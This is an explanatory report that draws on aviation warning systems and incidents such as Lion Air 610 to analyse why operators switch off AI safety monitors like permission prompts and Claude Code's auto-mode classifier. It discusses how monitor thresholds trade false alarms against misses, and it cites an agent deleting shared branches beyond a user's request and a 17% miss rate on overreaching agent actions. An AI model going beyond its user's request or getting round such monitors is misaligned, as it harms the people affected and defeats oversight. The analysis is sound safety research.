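# Why operators switch off warnings that misfire: evidence from aviation and what it predicts for AI safety monitors

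## Cockpit warnings and AI monitors: how each works and who can silence it

A safety monitor is a device or program that checks for a danger and warns a person or blocks an action when it detects one. Airliners have carried such monitors since the 1970s, and air traffic controllers have them on their screens. AI companies now attach monitors to chatbots and to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and use other software. All these monitors are sometimes wrong, and someone can turn most of them off. Will the people a safety monitor protects keep it on if it is often wrong?

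In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, disuse means neglecting or switching off automation that would help, and misuse means relying on automation more than its reliability warrants. Whether a monitor leads to disuse or misuse depends partly on what triggers it, what it requires people to do, and who can switch it off. Below, "operator" means the person who works with a system and receives its warnings, whether a pilot, a controller or the user of an AI agent. "Provider" means the company that builds or runs an AI system and its monitors.

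### Terrain warnings

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) warns a crew that the aircraft is too close to the ground or heading for it. The older ground proximity warning system relied mainly on a radar altimeter pointing straight down. The NBAA, the US business aviation association, explains that this system could therefore warn too late of a steep mountainside directly ahead. The enhanced system of 1996, EGPWS, fixed this by using satellite positioning and a stored map, and it remains a widely used make of TAWS.

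The computer takes the aircraft's position from GPS or the flight management computer and looks up the surrounding ground in a database of terrain and airports. It then projects the flight path forward and compares it with the stored terrain along and below that path. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for installers, *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), the system gives a look-ahead alert if the clearance over the ground ahead falls below a required minimum or the projected path runs into the ground. During the en-route part of a flight, alerts begin when terrain ahead comes within 700 feet of the aircraft's altitude, according to Frantz's *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The older checks, for problems such as sinking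 too fast or losing height after take-off, run alongside the look-ahead.

Alerts are either cautions or warnings. A caution requires the crew's immediate attention and normally a correction soon afterwards, while a warning requires immediate action. Plane & Pilot magazine describes a Honeywell unit that lights an amber lamp and plays "caution terrain" for a caution, and lights a red lamp and plays a message ending in "pull up" for a warning. The wording varies by maker; Garmin, for example, uses "Terrain Ahead - Pull Up" when impact is imminent.

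Inhibiting a warning means suppressing it with a switch while the rest of the equipment keeps working. The FAA tells designers to provide an inhibit switch on a TAWS. It should cover the look-ahead alerts, the alert for descending too early before a runway, and two of the older checks, for landing configuration and for dropping below the glideslope. Designers should make sure that no instinctive or habitual hand movement can operate the switch, and the FAA suggests putting a guard over it. The cockpit must show which functions are off, and the flight recorder should log the inhibition. On the fuller class of equipment, which airliners carry, inhibiting the look-ahead alerts should leave the older checks running. The NTSB describes a TAWS for smaller aircraft with a broader switch, which suppressed every spoken and visual caution and warning.

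The switch exists because a crew can have good reason to fly near the ground. An aircraft flying low by eye in clear weather may stay below the alerting height for long stretches, and the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts* (2023) acknowledges that the alerts can then distract the pilot. The NTSB (2018) notes that one such system had the switch because the surroundings of certain airports also set off unwanted alerts. The switch on these units has no timer. Frantz notes that inhibited alerts stay inhibited until the pilot acts again. The only reminder on the Honeywell unit is a small white light.

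### Collision avoidance in the air

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft, independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with identity and altitude, and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's position and closing speed. It gives no warning about an aircraft without a working transponder.

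TCAS II, the version that airliners carry, mostly uses the estimated time until the closest point of approach, because distance alone is a poor measure of danger between fast aircraft. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the first alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before that point and the second 15 to 35 seconds before it, with the shorter times at low altitude. If two jets at the same height above 20,000 feet are flying head-on and closing at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, they reach the 48-second threshold when they are about 12 nautical miles apart and the 35-second threshold at just under 9. When aircraft are already close but converging slowly, the time estimate would trigger an alert too late, so the system uses fixed distances instead.

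The first TCAS II alert is a traffic advisory, spoken as "Traffic, Traffic". The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre, but not manoeuvre on this advisory alone. The second is a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, Climb". The crew has about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, and the instruction takes priority over any from a controller. The FAA allows exceptions if complying would endanger the flight, or if the crew has definitely seen the aircraft that triggered the advisory and can keep clear of it. When both aircraft carry TCAS II in its full mode, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

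Pilots can silence TCAS partly or completely. In traffic-advisory-only mode, the crew still hears "Traffic, Traffic" but gets no instruction to climb or descend. Standby stops all transmissions, including the transponder's replies, so TCAS on nearby aircraft can't detect the plane either. The FAA advises crews to stay in the full mode as much as possible while airborne, but gives examples of when traffic-advisory-only mode may be justified, such as a take-off towards a helicopter the crew can already see.

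Some TCAS alerts turn off automatically. TCAS gives no climb or descend instructions below 1,000 feet above the ground, and a "pull up" warning from TAWS switches TCAS to the reduced mode until ten seconds after the terrain warning ends. Newer equipment offers a much narrower option for approaches to closely spaced runways. The crew designates one aircraft it has in sight, and the system suppresses alerts for that aircraft while keeping full protection against all others.

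### The controller's conflict alert

A conflict alert runs in the air traffic control computer and warns the controller when two aircraft are too close or soon will be. AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert* describes how an older US version worked in the airspace around airports. The computer discarded every pair of aircraft more than 40 seconds' flying time apart. It then projected each remaining pair's tracks 40 seconds ahead, assuming both aircraft would hold their course, speed and rate of climb, and compared the predicted separation with set limits. A second check caught pairs that were already too close, and a third looked for aircraft turning towards each other. According to EUROCONTROL (2017), Europe's air traffic management organisation, European systems give up to two minutes' warning where the geometry allows.

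In the US system for approach and departure control, the aircraft's label blinks and a rapid high-pitched tone sounds (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021, *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*). In the system for aircraft en route, the label blinks but no tone sounds. The controller must then immediately work out the reason for the alert and act on it, usually by giving one of the pilots a new heading or altitude.

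US en-route controllers can suppress an alert from their own position, but only in limited cases. Under *Section 13. Automation- En Route* of the FAA's rulebook for controllers, one command suppresses a single alert between specific aircraft. Another covers groups of military aircraft on special operations, for which the usual separation does not apply. By entering the suppression, the controller acknowledges the alert and confirms that they have acted or are about to act. EUROCONTROL also wants systems to let alerts be inhibited for individual flights and for set volumes of airspace, such as military exercise areas, and wants every controller concerned to know when this is done.

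Who may switch off air traffic control alerts varies widely by country. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, gives examples. At one Asia-Pacific service, controllers can turn off the alarms for an individual aircraft once they have noted it in the aircraft's label on the display. In one European country, a supervisor can turn off all alerts for one flight if a controller asks, for instance while an aircraft drops parachutists. In another, only engineers can switch off safety nets.

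### Four kinds of AI monitor

An AI monitor is a rule, prompt or separate model that checks the requests an AI system receives or the actions it takes, and then warns, asks for confirmation or blocks. Four kinds are relevant to this report.

The simplest AI monitor is the permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an AI agent's action before it runs. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The type of action triggers the prompt, with no estimate of whether the particular action is dangerous, so a harmless command and a ruinous one can produce the same prompt. The user must approve or refuse the action, but can also turn off some or all prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes rules that always allow a chosen type of action and a startup option that removes every prompt. A setting that lets an agent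 act without permission prompts is called a bypass mode.

The second kind replaces the person's approval with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, while most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

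When auto mode blocks an action, the software sends the refusal back to the agent and tells it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The software stops and alerts the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The user can adjust what the classifier treats as trusted, what it blocks and what it exempts, or can leave auto mode for another setting, including the bypass. As a precaution against careless settings, Anthropic designed auto mode to drop known blanket permissions when it starts, such as one for all shell commands, because they would keep the most damaging commands from reaching the classifier.

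A third monitor checks a chatbot's conversations with two classifiers. One scores the user's message before the chatbot answers, and the other scores the answer before or while the user receives it. If either score passes a set limit, the provider's software refuses or cuts the answer short. Users normally cannot turn the monitor off. The provider sets the limit and decides who, if anyone, is exempt. A user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question, give up or try a competitor's chatbot.

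The fourth kind reads transcripts after the work is finished. A model scores the record of a conversation or an agent's session for signs of misuse or misbehaviour, and sends suspicious ones to a review team at the provider or at the firm that uses the agent. The reviewers are the operators here, and the user may never learn that an alert existed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which examines behaviour over days or weeks and changes the system to prevent future harm. A transcript monitor cannot undo the act that triggered it, so its value depends on what the team does next. The team or its managers can silence it by raising the score needed to trigger an alert. Leaving the queue unread has much the same effect without changing any settings.

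### Four outcomes and one threshold

A monitor that either warns or stays silent can be right in two ways (hits and correct rejections) and wrong in two (false alarms and misses). These terms come from signal detection theory, which Ruskin and colleagues apply to air traffic control.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor warns or blocks** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Monitor stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

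The top right cell includes some nuisance alerts as well as equipment faults. A nuisance alert is correct by the system's own rule but useless to the operator in that situation. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector that works as intended but sounds for burnt toast. Something similar happens in aviation when two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways briefly point at each other. A computer that extends their tracks in straight lines predicts a collision, although both aircraft will keep turning and stay safely apart. Nuisance alerts also include warnings of real conflicts that the controller has already spotted and dealt with, so not all of them are false alarms in the table's sense. Official definitions differ too. EUROCONTROL's is nearly the same as the one given here, while the FAA, in its TAWS guidance, attributes nuisance alerts to a badly set alerting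 threshold.

Behind the warning there is usually a number: seconds to closest approach, feet of clearance, a classifier's score. The monitor compares it with a threshold. Write *s* for a danger score and *t* for the threshold, and let the monitor warn whenever *s* ≥ *t*. Two rates then describe its performance:

- hit rate = P(*s* ≥ *t* | danger present)
- false-alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *t* | danger absent)

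The miss rate is one minus the hit rate. Raising the threshold *t* can only lower the hit rate and the false-alarm rate or leave them unchanged, so false alarms fall while misses rise, and lowering *t* does the reverse. Suppose a classifier scores actions from 0 to 100, with dangerous ones mostly above 60, harmless ones mostly below 40, and some of each in between. A threshold of 60 lets through the dangerous actions in the middle band, while a threshold of 40 stops every action in that band, including the harmless ones. As long as the two groups overlap, no threshold can stop every dangerous action and let every harmless one through. The share of warnings that are true, called the monitor's precision, depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs among all the cases the monitor examines.

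Designers of conflict alerts face the trade-off when they choose how far ahead the system should look. A longer projection gives the controller more time to act, but the aircraft also has more time to turn or level off, so a straight-line prediction is less reliable. EUROCONTROL accepts that an air traffic service provider may have to limit the warning time to keep nuisance alerts tolerable, and that a system tuned this way will not give adequate warning of every relevant conflict.

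Better information can reduce the overlap between safe and dangerous cases. ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II, allows for uncertainty in the position and speed of other aircraft. According to the FAA, it issues fewer climb and descend instructions while giving equivalent protection against collision. In Anthropic's auto mode, a quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check uses more computation to reason through only the actions the first has flagged. The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

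Operators seldom set a warning's threshold themselves. A pilot who thinks the terrain clearance that triggers a TAWS alert is too cautious for a particular flight cannot reduce it with the inhibit switch, which only turns alerts on or off. A Claude Code user who tires of permission prompts can write a narrow rule that exempts one type of command, but removing all the prompts takes less work to set up.

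## What disuse is, and when switching off is right

Removing every permission prompt and inhibiting every terrain alert are both blunt responses to a monitor that interrupts too often, and either can be sensible or a mistake. Human-factors researchers often classify such choices using four terms from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Use means operators choosing to turn automation on or off. A pilot who engages the autopilot after take-off and disconnects it before landing is using it both times. Under this definition, switching automation off doesn't in itself count as a failure.

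Misuse, or overreliance, can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. In 1995 the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation. In some paper mills, for example, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse of warning systems. "Underusing" implies a right amount of use, so turning off a device that does no good isn't disuse.

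Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function, or impose automation on a workplace, without due regard for how it will affect the people who have to work with it. Managers of Washington's Metro had barred train drivers from taking manual control in bad weather, and the policy contributed to a collision in January 1996. Abuse can later lead to misuse and disuse. A crew that inhibits a warning may be reacting to a designer's decision years earlier about how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses.

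Whether operators use automation depends partly on their trust in it, their mental workload, the risk they perceive and their confidence in their own skill. People tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than themselves. A pilot who has flown the same valley for years may therefore ignore a terrain alert that a newcomer would obey, even if both trust the equipment equally.

A heavy workload can either increase or decrease an operator's use of automation. A busy operator has more to gain from help but less time to work out whether the help is any good, and laboratory experiments that made tasks harder often failed to change how much people used automation. The effect of perceived risk is also hard to predict, since an operator who has never met a danger may judge it rarer than it is. These factors also interact, and people differ widely. Parasuraman and Riley conclude that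 automation use is difficult to predict. A provider that counts its false alarms might forecast roughly how many users will turn a monitor off, but would struggle to predict which ones.

### From slow response to removal

In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin published a letter titled "Why are people turning off our alarms?" The year before, a Conrail locomotive had run past a stop signal in Maryland into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and investigators found tape over the whistle that should have warned the crew. Sorkin's letter is now a standard reference for the point that operators often find alerts intrusive and unpleasant, even though designers intend them to help.

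Pilots still described alerts that way 17 years later. *Auditory Alert Characteristics* (Peryer, Noyes and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 50 commercial pilots about the sounds on their flight decks. Just over half rated the alerts as too loud, 46% reported that an alert had impaired their performance when they were busy, and 74% had been startled by one. One pilot wrote that silencing the noise temporarily came before flying well, analysing the problem or solving it. Another described a tendency to block loud warnings out, and worried that practice in ignoring them was dangerous.

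The sample is small, and most of the pilots came through a single professional organisation, so the percentages may not hold for pilots in general. The pilots who complained may still value warnings. Peryer and colleagues cite an older Lufthansa survey in which 98% of pilots called sound alerts extremely important to safety and almost all of them complained about the volume.

Disuse takes several forms, which leave the operator with less and less protection.

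The mildest form of disuse is delay, in which the operator acts on the warning only after checking whether it is true. At low altitude, a TCAS instruction to climb may leave the crew 15 seconds. If they spend the first ten looking for the other aircraft, they have five left to respond.

If an operator ignores a warning without muting it, everyone else in the cockpit or control room can still hear it, and a colleague may respond. Muting removes that chance, leaving only a lamp or a message that someone has to notice.

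Inhibiting usually stops both sound and light, and the reason for it may pass while the switch stays where it is.

Removal is the most extreme form of disuse. A mechanic disconnects the unit, a pilot pulls its circuit breaker, or a user uninstalls the software. The next person to use the equipment has no warning and may not know that one is missing. Taping over a whistle falls between muting and removal, because the tape only dulls the sound but stays in place for the next crew.

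The form alone doesn't settle whether the operator did wrong. Ten seconds' delay can be fatal, while removing a broken alarm may cost nothing.

### When a warning is worth keeping

Turning a warning off is disuse only if the warning would have done more good than harm. For a single flight, that is true if

*p · h · r · L > f · c*

where

- *p* is the chance of meeting the danger on that flight and failing to avoid it without the warning
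- *h* is the monitor's hit rate for such dangers
- *r* is the share of true warnings that the crew acts on in time
- *L* is the loss that acting in time averts
- *f* is the number of false alarms on the flight
- *c* is the cost of each false alarm, in lost time, distraction and irritation.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the danger arises once in 100,000 flights, the monitor detects 90% of cases, crews act in time on 80% of true warnings, and an accident costs $500 million in lives and property. On average the warning saves 0.00001 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $500 million, or $3,600 per flight. If it also gives 20 false alarms per flight at $5 each, those cost only $100, so the crew should keep it on.

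The warning would still be worth having at 700 false alarms per flight if nothing else changed. But people who hear many false alarms respond less to true ones, so *r* falls as *f* rises. Even so, *r* would have to drop from 80% to about 2% before this warning did more harm than good.

An operator may do the sum differently. Suppose the operator bears all the cost of the false alarms but only 1% of the loss from an accident. The benefit that counts for this person is $36, which is less than $100, and the warning goes off. Two other changes to the figures lead to the same $36:

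| Case | Benefit per flight | Cost per flight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator counts everyone's losses | $3,600 | $100 | Keep on |
| The operator counts only a personal 1% of the loss | $36 | $100 | Switch off, at others' expense |
| The operator believes the danger is 100 times rarer than it is | $36 | $100 | Switch off, by mistake |
| The crew would avoid 99 in 100 of these dangers unaided | $36 | $100 | Switch off, rightly |

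An observer in the cockpit would see the crew switch off the warning in each of the last three cases. Only the crew that would avoid the danger without the warning is right to switch it off. A pilot flying low in clear weather, with the hills in view, may well be in that position. But an overconfident pilot can believe they don't need the warning when they lack the skill to do without it, and the case for switching it off weakens as soon as cloud hides the hills.

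Pilots have a strong reason to weigh a warning's benefit against its false alarms correctly, because they are on board. In the example, the warning is worth its false alarms to an operator who bears at least about 2.8% of the loss, or $14 million. A pilot who values survival at more than that should keep it on out of self-interest alone. Software users put up with nearly every interruption but often have much less at stake. If a programmer's AI agent deletes a company database, the programmer may lose a weekend or a job, while the company and its customers bear most of the damage. If a chatbot helps someone to harm a stranger, the user may lose nothing.

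The $5 is the least reliable number in the example. A false alarm usually takes only a few seconds of attention, but occasionally it leads to something worse. Peryer and colleagues quote a pilot who reported accidentally hitting the alternate landing-gear switch while trying to silence a loud, continuous warning. If one false alarm in a million led to a $500 million accident, each false alarm would have an expected cost of $500 on top of the irritation. Twenty per flight would then cost $10,000, far more than the warning saves. A calculation that counts only the annoyance of false alarms can therefore favour keeping a warning that does net harm.

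### When the automation acts by itself

A false warning can lead to an accident only if a person reacts badly to it. Some safety systems move the controls themselves, so a false activation takes effect unless somebody overrides it. For these systems, *r* drops out of the condition above, because nobody has to respond for the protection to work, but the cost of a false activation can rise from a few dollars to the loss of the whole aircraft.

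AI monitors include both types. A permission prompt waits for the user, whereas a classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action without user input. A wrongful block usually does less harm than a flight control fault because the user can run the command later. However, an agent stopped halfway through a job may leave files in an inconsistent state.

In three aviation cases, automatic protection acted on bad data about the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Airliners therefore measure it with small vanes on the fuselage, and some automatically push the nose down when it gets too large. A wrong reading can trigger this response when the aircraft is flying normally.

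#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had such a system, called MCAS, which lowered the nose by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that it took its data from a single sensor. Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned MCAS.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX with a faulty sensor from Denpasar to Jakarta. The fault set off both a warning and an automatic action, so the two can be compared on the same flight. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off and ran for the whole flight, about an hour and a half. The captain compared the instruments, worked out that those on the left were wrong, and let the first officer fly by those on the right, after which the crew could tolerate the shaking.

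Three times during the climb, the aircraft did not climb as it should, and the first officer said it was "too heavy to hold back". The captain then set the stabiliser trim switches to cutout, which disconnected the motor that MCAS was driving, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand. When he switched the motor back on while working through the checklists, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. He didn't know that MCAS existed, but he had tried both settings and seen that the aircraft was under control with the motor off.

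The crew were right to disable the trim, but KNKT was more critical of what they did next. Boeing had recorded 27 cases of the stick shaker activating during or shortly after take-off on a 737 between 2001 and 2018. Eighteen of those crews returned to the airport, three diverted, and only five went on to their destination, including this one. After landing, the captain reported three warning messages but not the stick shaker, the runaway trim or his use of the cutout switches, which the crew returned to normal, so engineers had little reason to suspect a bad sensor. A message should have told the crew that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software included it only on aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not bought.

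The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. Its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in just over five minutes, and each time the pilots trimmed it back up. The captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed up for only three seconds before MCAS pushed the nose down again for eight seconds, and the crew soon lost control. All 189 people aboard died. The crew had not used the cutout switches, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, and the investigators found that the designers had wrongly assumed how pilots would respond to such a fault. Less than five months later, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after its crew faced another false angle-of-attack reading.

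On flight 610, switching off would have been right, and failing to do so was fatal. It is hard to blame the crew for much of that, because they were dealing with a continuous stick shaker, conflicting speeds and altitudes, and a system nobody had told them about. The previous crew's discovery was also not in the maintenance log.

#### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to put out brief false values. These units are computers that pass airspeed, angle of attack and other measurements to the flight controls. If one unit's angle of attack differed sharply from the other two, the flight control computers were designed to ignore it and use a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) explains that this worked very well except when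 several false spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart.

That happened two minutes after the fault began. The computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

Shutting down the faulty unit would have ended the spikes, since the ATSB found that its abnormal behaviour continued until someone switched it off. But the crew had little chance of finding this out in time, because they were receiving a stream of mostly false warnings and the unit was labelling its bad air data as valid. The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. Airbus later gave pilots a procedure for the fault and redesigned the software.

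Pilots should still normally fly with the protection on. The pitch-down on flight 72 was the only known one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The chance of a false activation was tiny over all those hours, but high on flight 72 once the unit had failed. The condition for keeping a system on can therefore be met for the fleet but not for a particular aircraft with a known fault.

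#### Lufthansa flight 1829

The crew of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 had more time. On 5 November 2014, as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. The reading was harmless at first, but the angle that triggers the stall protection gets smaller as the aircraft flies faster. By the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, that angle had fallen to 4.2 degrees, so the computers treated an ordinary climb as an approaching stall and lowered the nose.

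The co-pilot pulled the sidestick back by up to three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. According to the German investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015), the captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The aircraft had three sensors, and its computers rejected whichever reading strayed too far from the average. Because two sensors had frozen at nearly the same angle, the computers rejected the reading from the working one.

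The crew exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. The crew first turned off the third air data unit, which was receiving the correct reading, and nothing changed. Sixteen minutes later the technicians wrote that the other two sensors might be frozen. About 55 minutes after the protection first pushed the nose down, the crew turned off the second unit, and the flight controls reverted to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain could stop pulling, the autopilot worked again, and the flight landed safely in Munich.

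Blocked sensors can also stop a protection from triggering when it is needed. According to the accident archive BAAA, an A320 crew near Perpignan improvised a low-level demonstration of the angle-of-attack protections, unaware that blocked sensors had made it impossible for the protections to trigger. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea. Relying on a protection that isn't working is misuse, and this crew needed the same system that the Lufthansa crew had to disable.

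Airbus and the regulators responded to the Lufthansa incident by making the switch-off an official emergency procedure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) gave airlines two days to add it to the flight manual. If the nose keeps dropping at a safe speed and pulling back on the sidestick doesn't stop it, the crew must immediately turn off two of the three air data units. The directive also lists two patterns on the speed display that require the same action, so that crews can act before the nose drops. A pilot who follows this procedure is using the automation correctly, even though it removes a major protection in flight.

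The permission was temporary. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2019), confirmed that the procedure still helped on aircraft not yet modified, but ruled that airlines had to remove it from the manual for modified aircraft.

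## Why most warnings of rare dangers are false

Faulty data caused the false activations on the Lion Air, Qantas and Lufthansa flights. But even a monitor with reliable sensors and low error rates can give mostly false warnings if the danger it looks for is rare. Engineers can replace a bad sensor, but nobody would want to make the danger more common.

### False alarms and nuisance alerts

The right fix for an unwanted warning depends on its cause. The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), which gives guidance to designers of cockpit alerts, distinguishes false alerts, which result from a failure of the alerting system or its sensors, from nuisance alerts, which come from a system that works as designed. According to EUROCONTROL, false alerts in air traffic control can come from radar reflections or from split tracks, in which the computer registers one aircraft as two.

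Better detection fixes a split track, because merging the position data correctly removes the phantom second aircraft and the alert it caused. But many nuisance alerts occur even when detection is accurate, because the alerting rule doesn't fit the situation. Suppose an airliner is climbing towards another, but its crew has set the autopilot to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. The computer has both positions right and predicts a conflict only because its rule assumes that the climb will continue. Aircraft can transmit the level their crews have selected, and EUROCONTROL recommends using it to make the predictions more relevant. Terrain warnings can have the same problem, as when a TAWS alerts within 700 feet of the ground on flights that may legally cruise at 500 feet.

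The distinction between nuisance alerts and false alarms applies to AI monitors too. A permission prompt for a harmless command is a nuisance alert, because the software is correctly following a rule to ask before every command. Only a narrower rule would prevent it. When auto mode's classifier blocks a harmless command because it misclassified it, that is a false alarm, and a more accurate classifier would help.

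The FAA asks designers to make the system automatically inhibit alerts that are unnecessary in a particular phase of flight. If the system cannot recognise the situation, such as a landing with an unusual flap setting, the crew should be able to inhibit the alert. The crew also needs a way to silence alerts that result from a fault and interfere with safe flying. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main way of doing this.

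Operators and engineers may disagree about whether a warning is false. In research on car collision warnings, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) distinguishes random alarms that a driver cannot interpret from alarms in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. *False Alarms and Human-Machine Warning Systems* (Zabyshny and Ragland, 2003) points out that researchers usually decide which alarms count as false, while people may change their behaviour according to their own view. A provider that counts only its classifier's errors may therefore underestimate how many of its warnings users consider wrong.

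### 313 false alerts out of 315

Conflict alerts at one air traffic service went wrong in both ways. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (2024), a Cranfield University study by Diack, Blundell and Li, covers the 315 short-term conflict alerts that a control system recorded in West African upper airspace from January to November 2023. Three controllers, two of them with more than 20 years' experience, checked how many aircraft each alert really involved and whether those aircraft had come closer together than the minimum separation.

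| What the three controllers found | Alerts |
|---|---|
| One aircraft, which the system had tracked as two | 229 |
| No aircraft, only false positions | 29 |
| Two aircraft, far enough apart | 55 |
| Two aircraft, too close | 2 |

So 313 of the alerts, or 99.4%, were false. (The paper prints 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in another, but its counts give 99.4%.)

The 258 alerts without a second aircraft came from a detection fault. The system combined radar positions, which arrive every 5 to 12 seconds, with positions that aircraft broadcast every second, and it failed to line them up. Diack and colleagues recommend synchronising the two.

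Diack and colleagues trace the other 55 to controllers' habit of closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of flights they had to manage. In one example, an aircraft leaving at 37,000 feet and another entering at 36,000 were properly separated, but the alert went off anyway. Diack and colleagues do not explain why closing the record has this effect, but the EUROCONTROL guidelines suggest a possible reason. The minimum vertical separation can be 1,000 or 2,000 feet depending on whether the aircraft are approved for the closer spacing, and an aircraft of unknown status gets the larger figure. If that is what happened, these were nuisance alerts that better radar would not have prevented. Controllers could have prevented them by leaving the record open until the aircraft had gone, as Diack and colleagues recommend.

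They also surveyed 26 controllers about the false alerts. Nineteen (73%) said the alerts increased their workload, and ten (38%) said the alerts reduced their situation awareness (their grasp of where the traffic was and where it was going). Three reported no effect. When asked how they usually responded, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while seven (27%) said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. The questions were yes-or-no and already described the alerts as false, and nobody measured workload or awareness directly.

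No incident followed in those 11 months. The system had other alarms that worked well, including one that predicts conflicts further ahead, and the controllers may have relied on those. There were only two true alerts in the whole period, so most controllers probably never saw one. A controller who inhibited every alert would most likely not have missed a true one, and so would not have learned how risky that was.

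### Why low error rates are not enough

Repairing the double tracks would have left 57 alerts, of which two were true. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed why removing faults may not be enough. Even if a system that warns drivers of imminent crashes detects most of them and seldom gives a false alarm, only a small proportion of its warnings will be true, because crashes are so rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had made the same point about automated detectors in general, including very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds.

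The argument is a short piece of arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, which here is the share of harmless cases that trigger a warning and not, as in the earlier cost comparison, the number of false alarms on a flight. Out of *N* cases, *pN* are dangerous, and the monitor warns of *hpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and the monitor warns of *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the true warnings by all the warnings gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

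*precision = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)*

It is sometimes easier to compare true warnings with false ones:

*true warnings / false warnings = p / (1 − p) × h / f*

If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, there are 999 harmless cases for each dangerous one. For most warnings to be true, the hit rate *h* must then be more than 999 times the false-alarm rate *f*. Even a monitor that caught every danger would have to give a false alarm in fewer than about one in 1,000 harmless cases. Once the hit rate is 80% or 90%, raising it further adds little precision, because it cannot exceed 100%. Most of the gain has to come from fewer false alarms or a higher base rate.

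Zabyshny and Ragland suggest raising the base rate by warning drivers of possible conflicts, which are much more common than collisions. Air traffic control already does something similar, with conflict alerts that warn of lost separation as well as impending crashes. This makes more of the warnings true, but partly by redefining the danger. A driver who was about to brake anyway may still consider the warning false.

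Teams that watch computer networks for intruders have the same problem on a larger scale. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

### A worked example: Claude Code's auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the full two-stage check had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% (*f* = 0.004). It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what the user wanted (*h* = 0.83).

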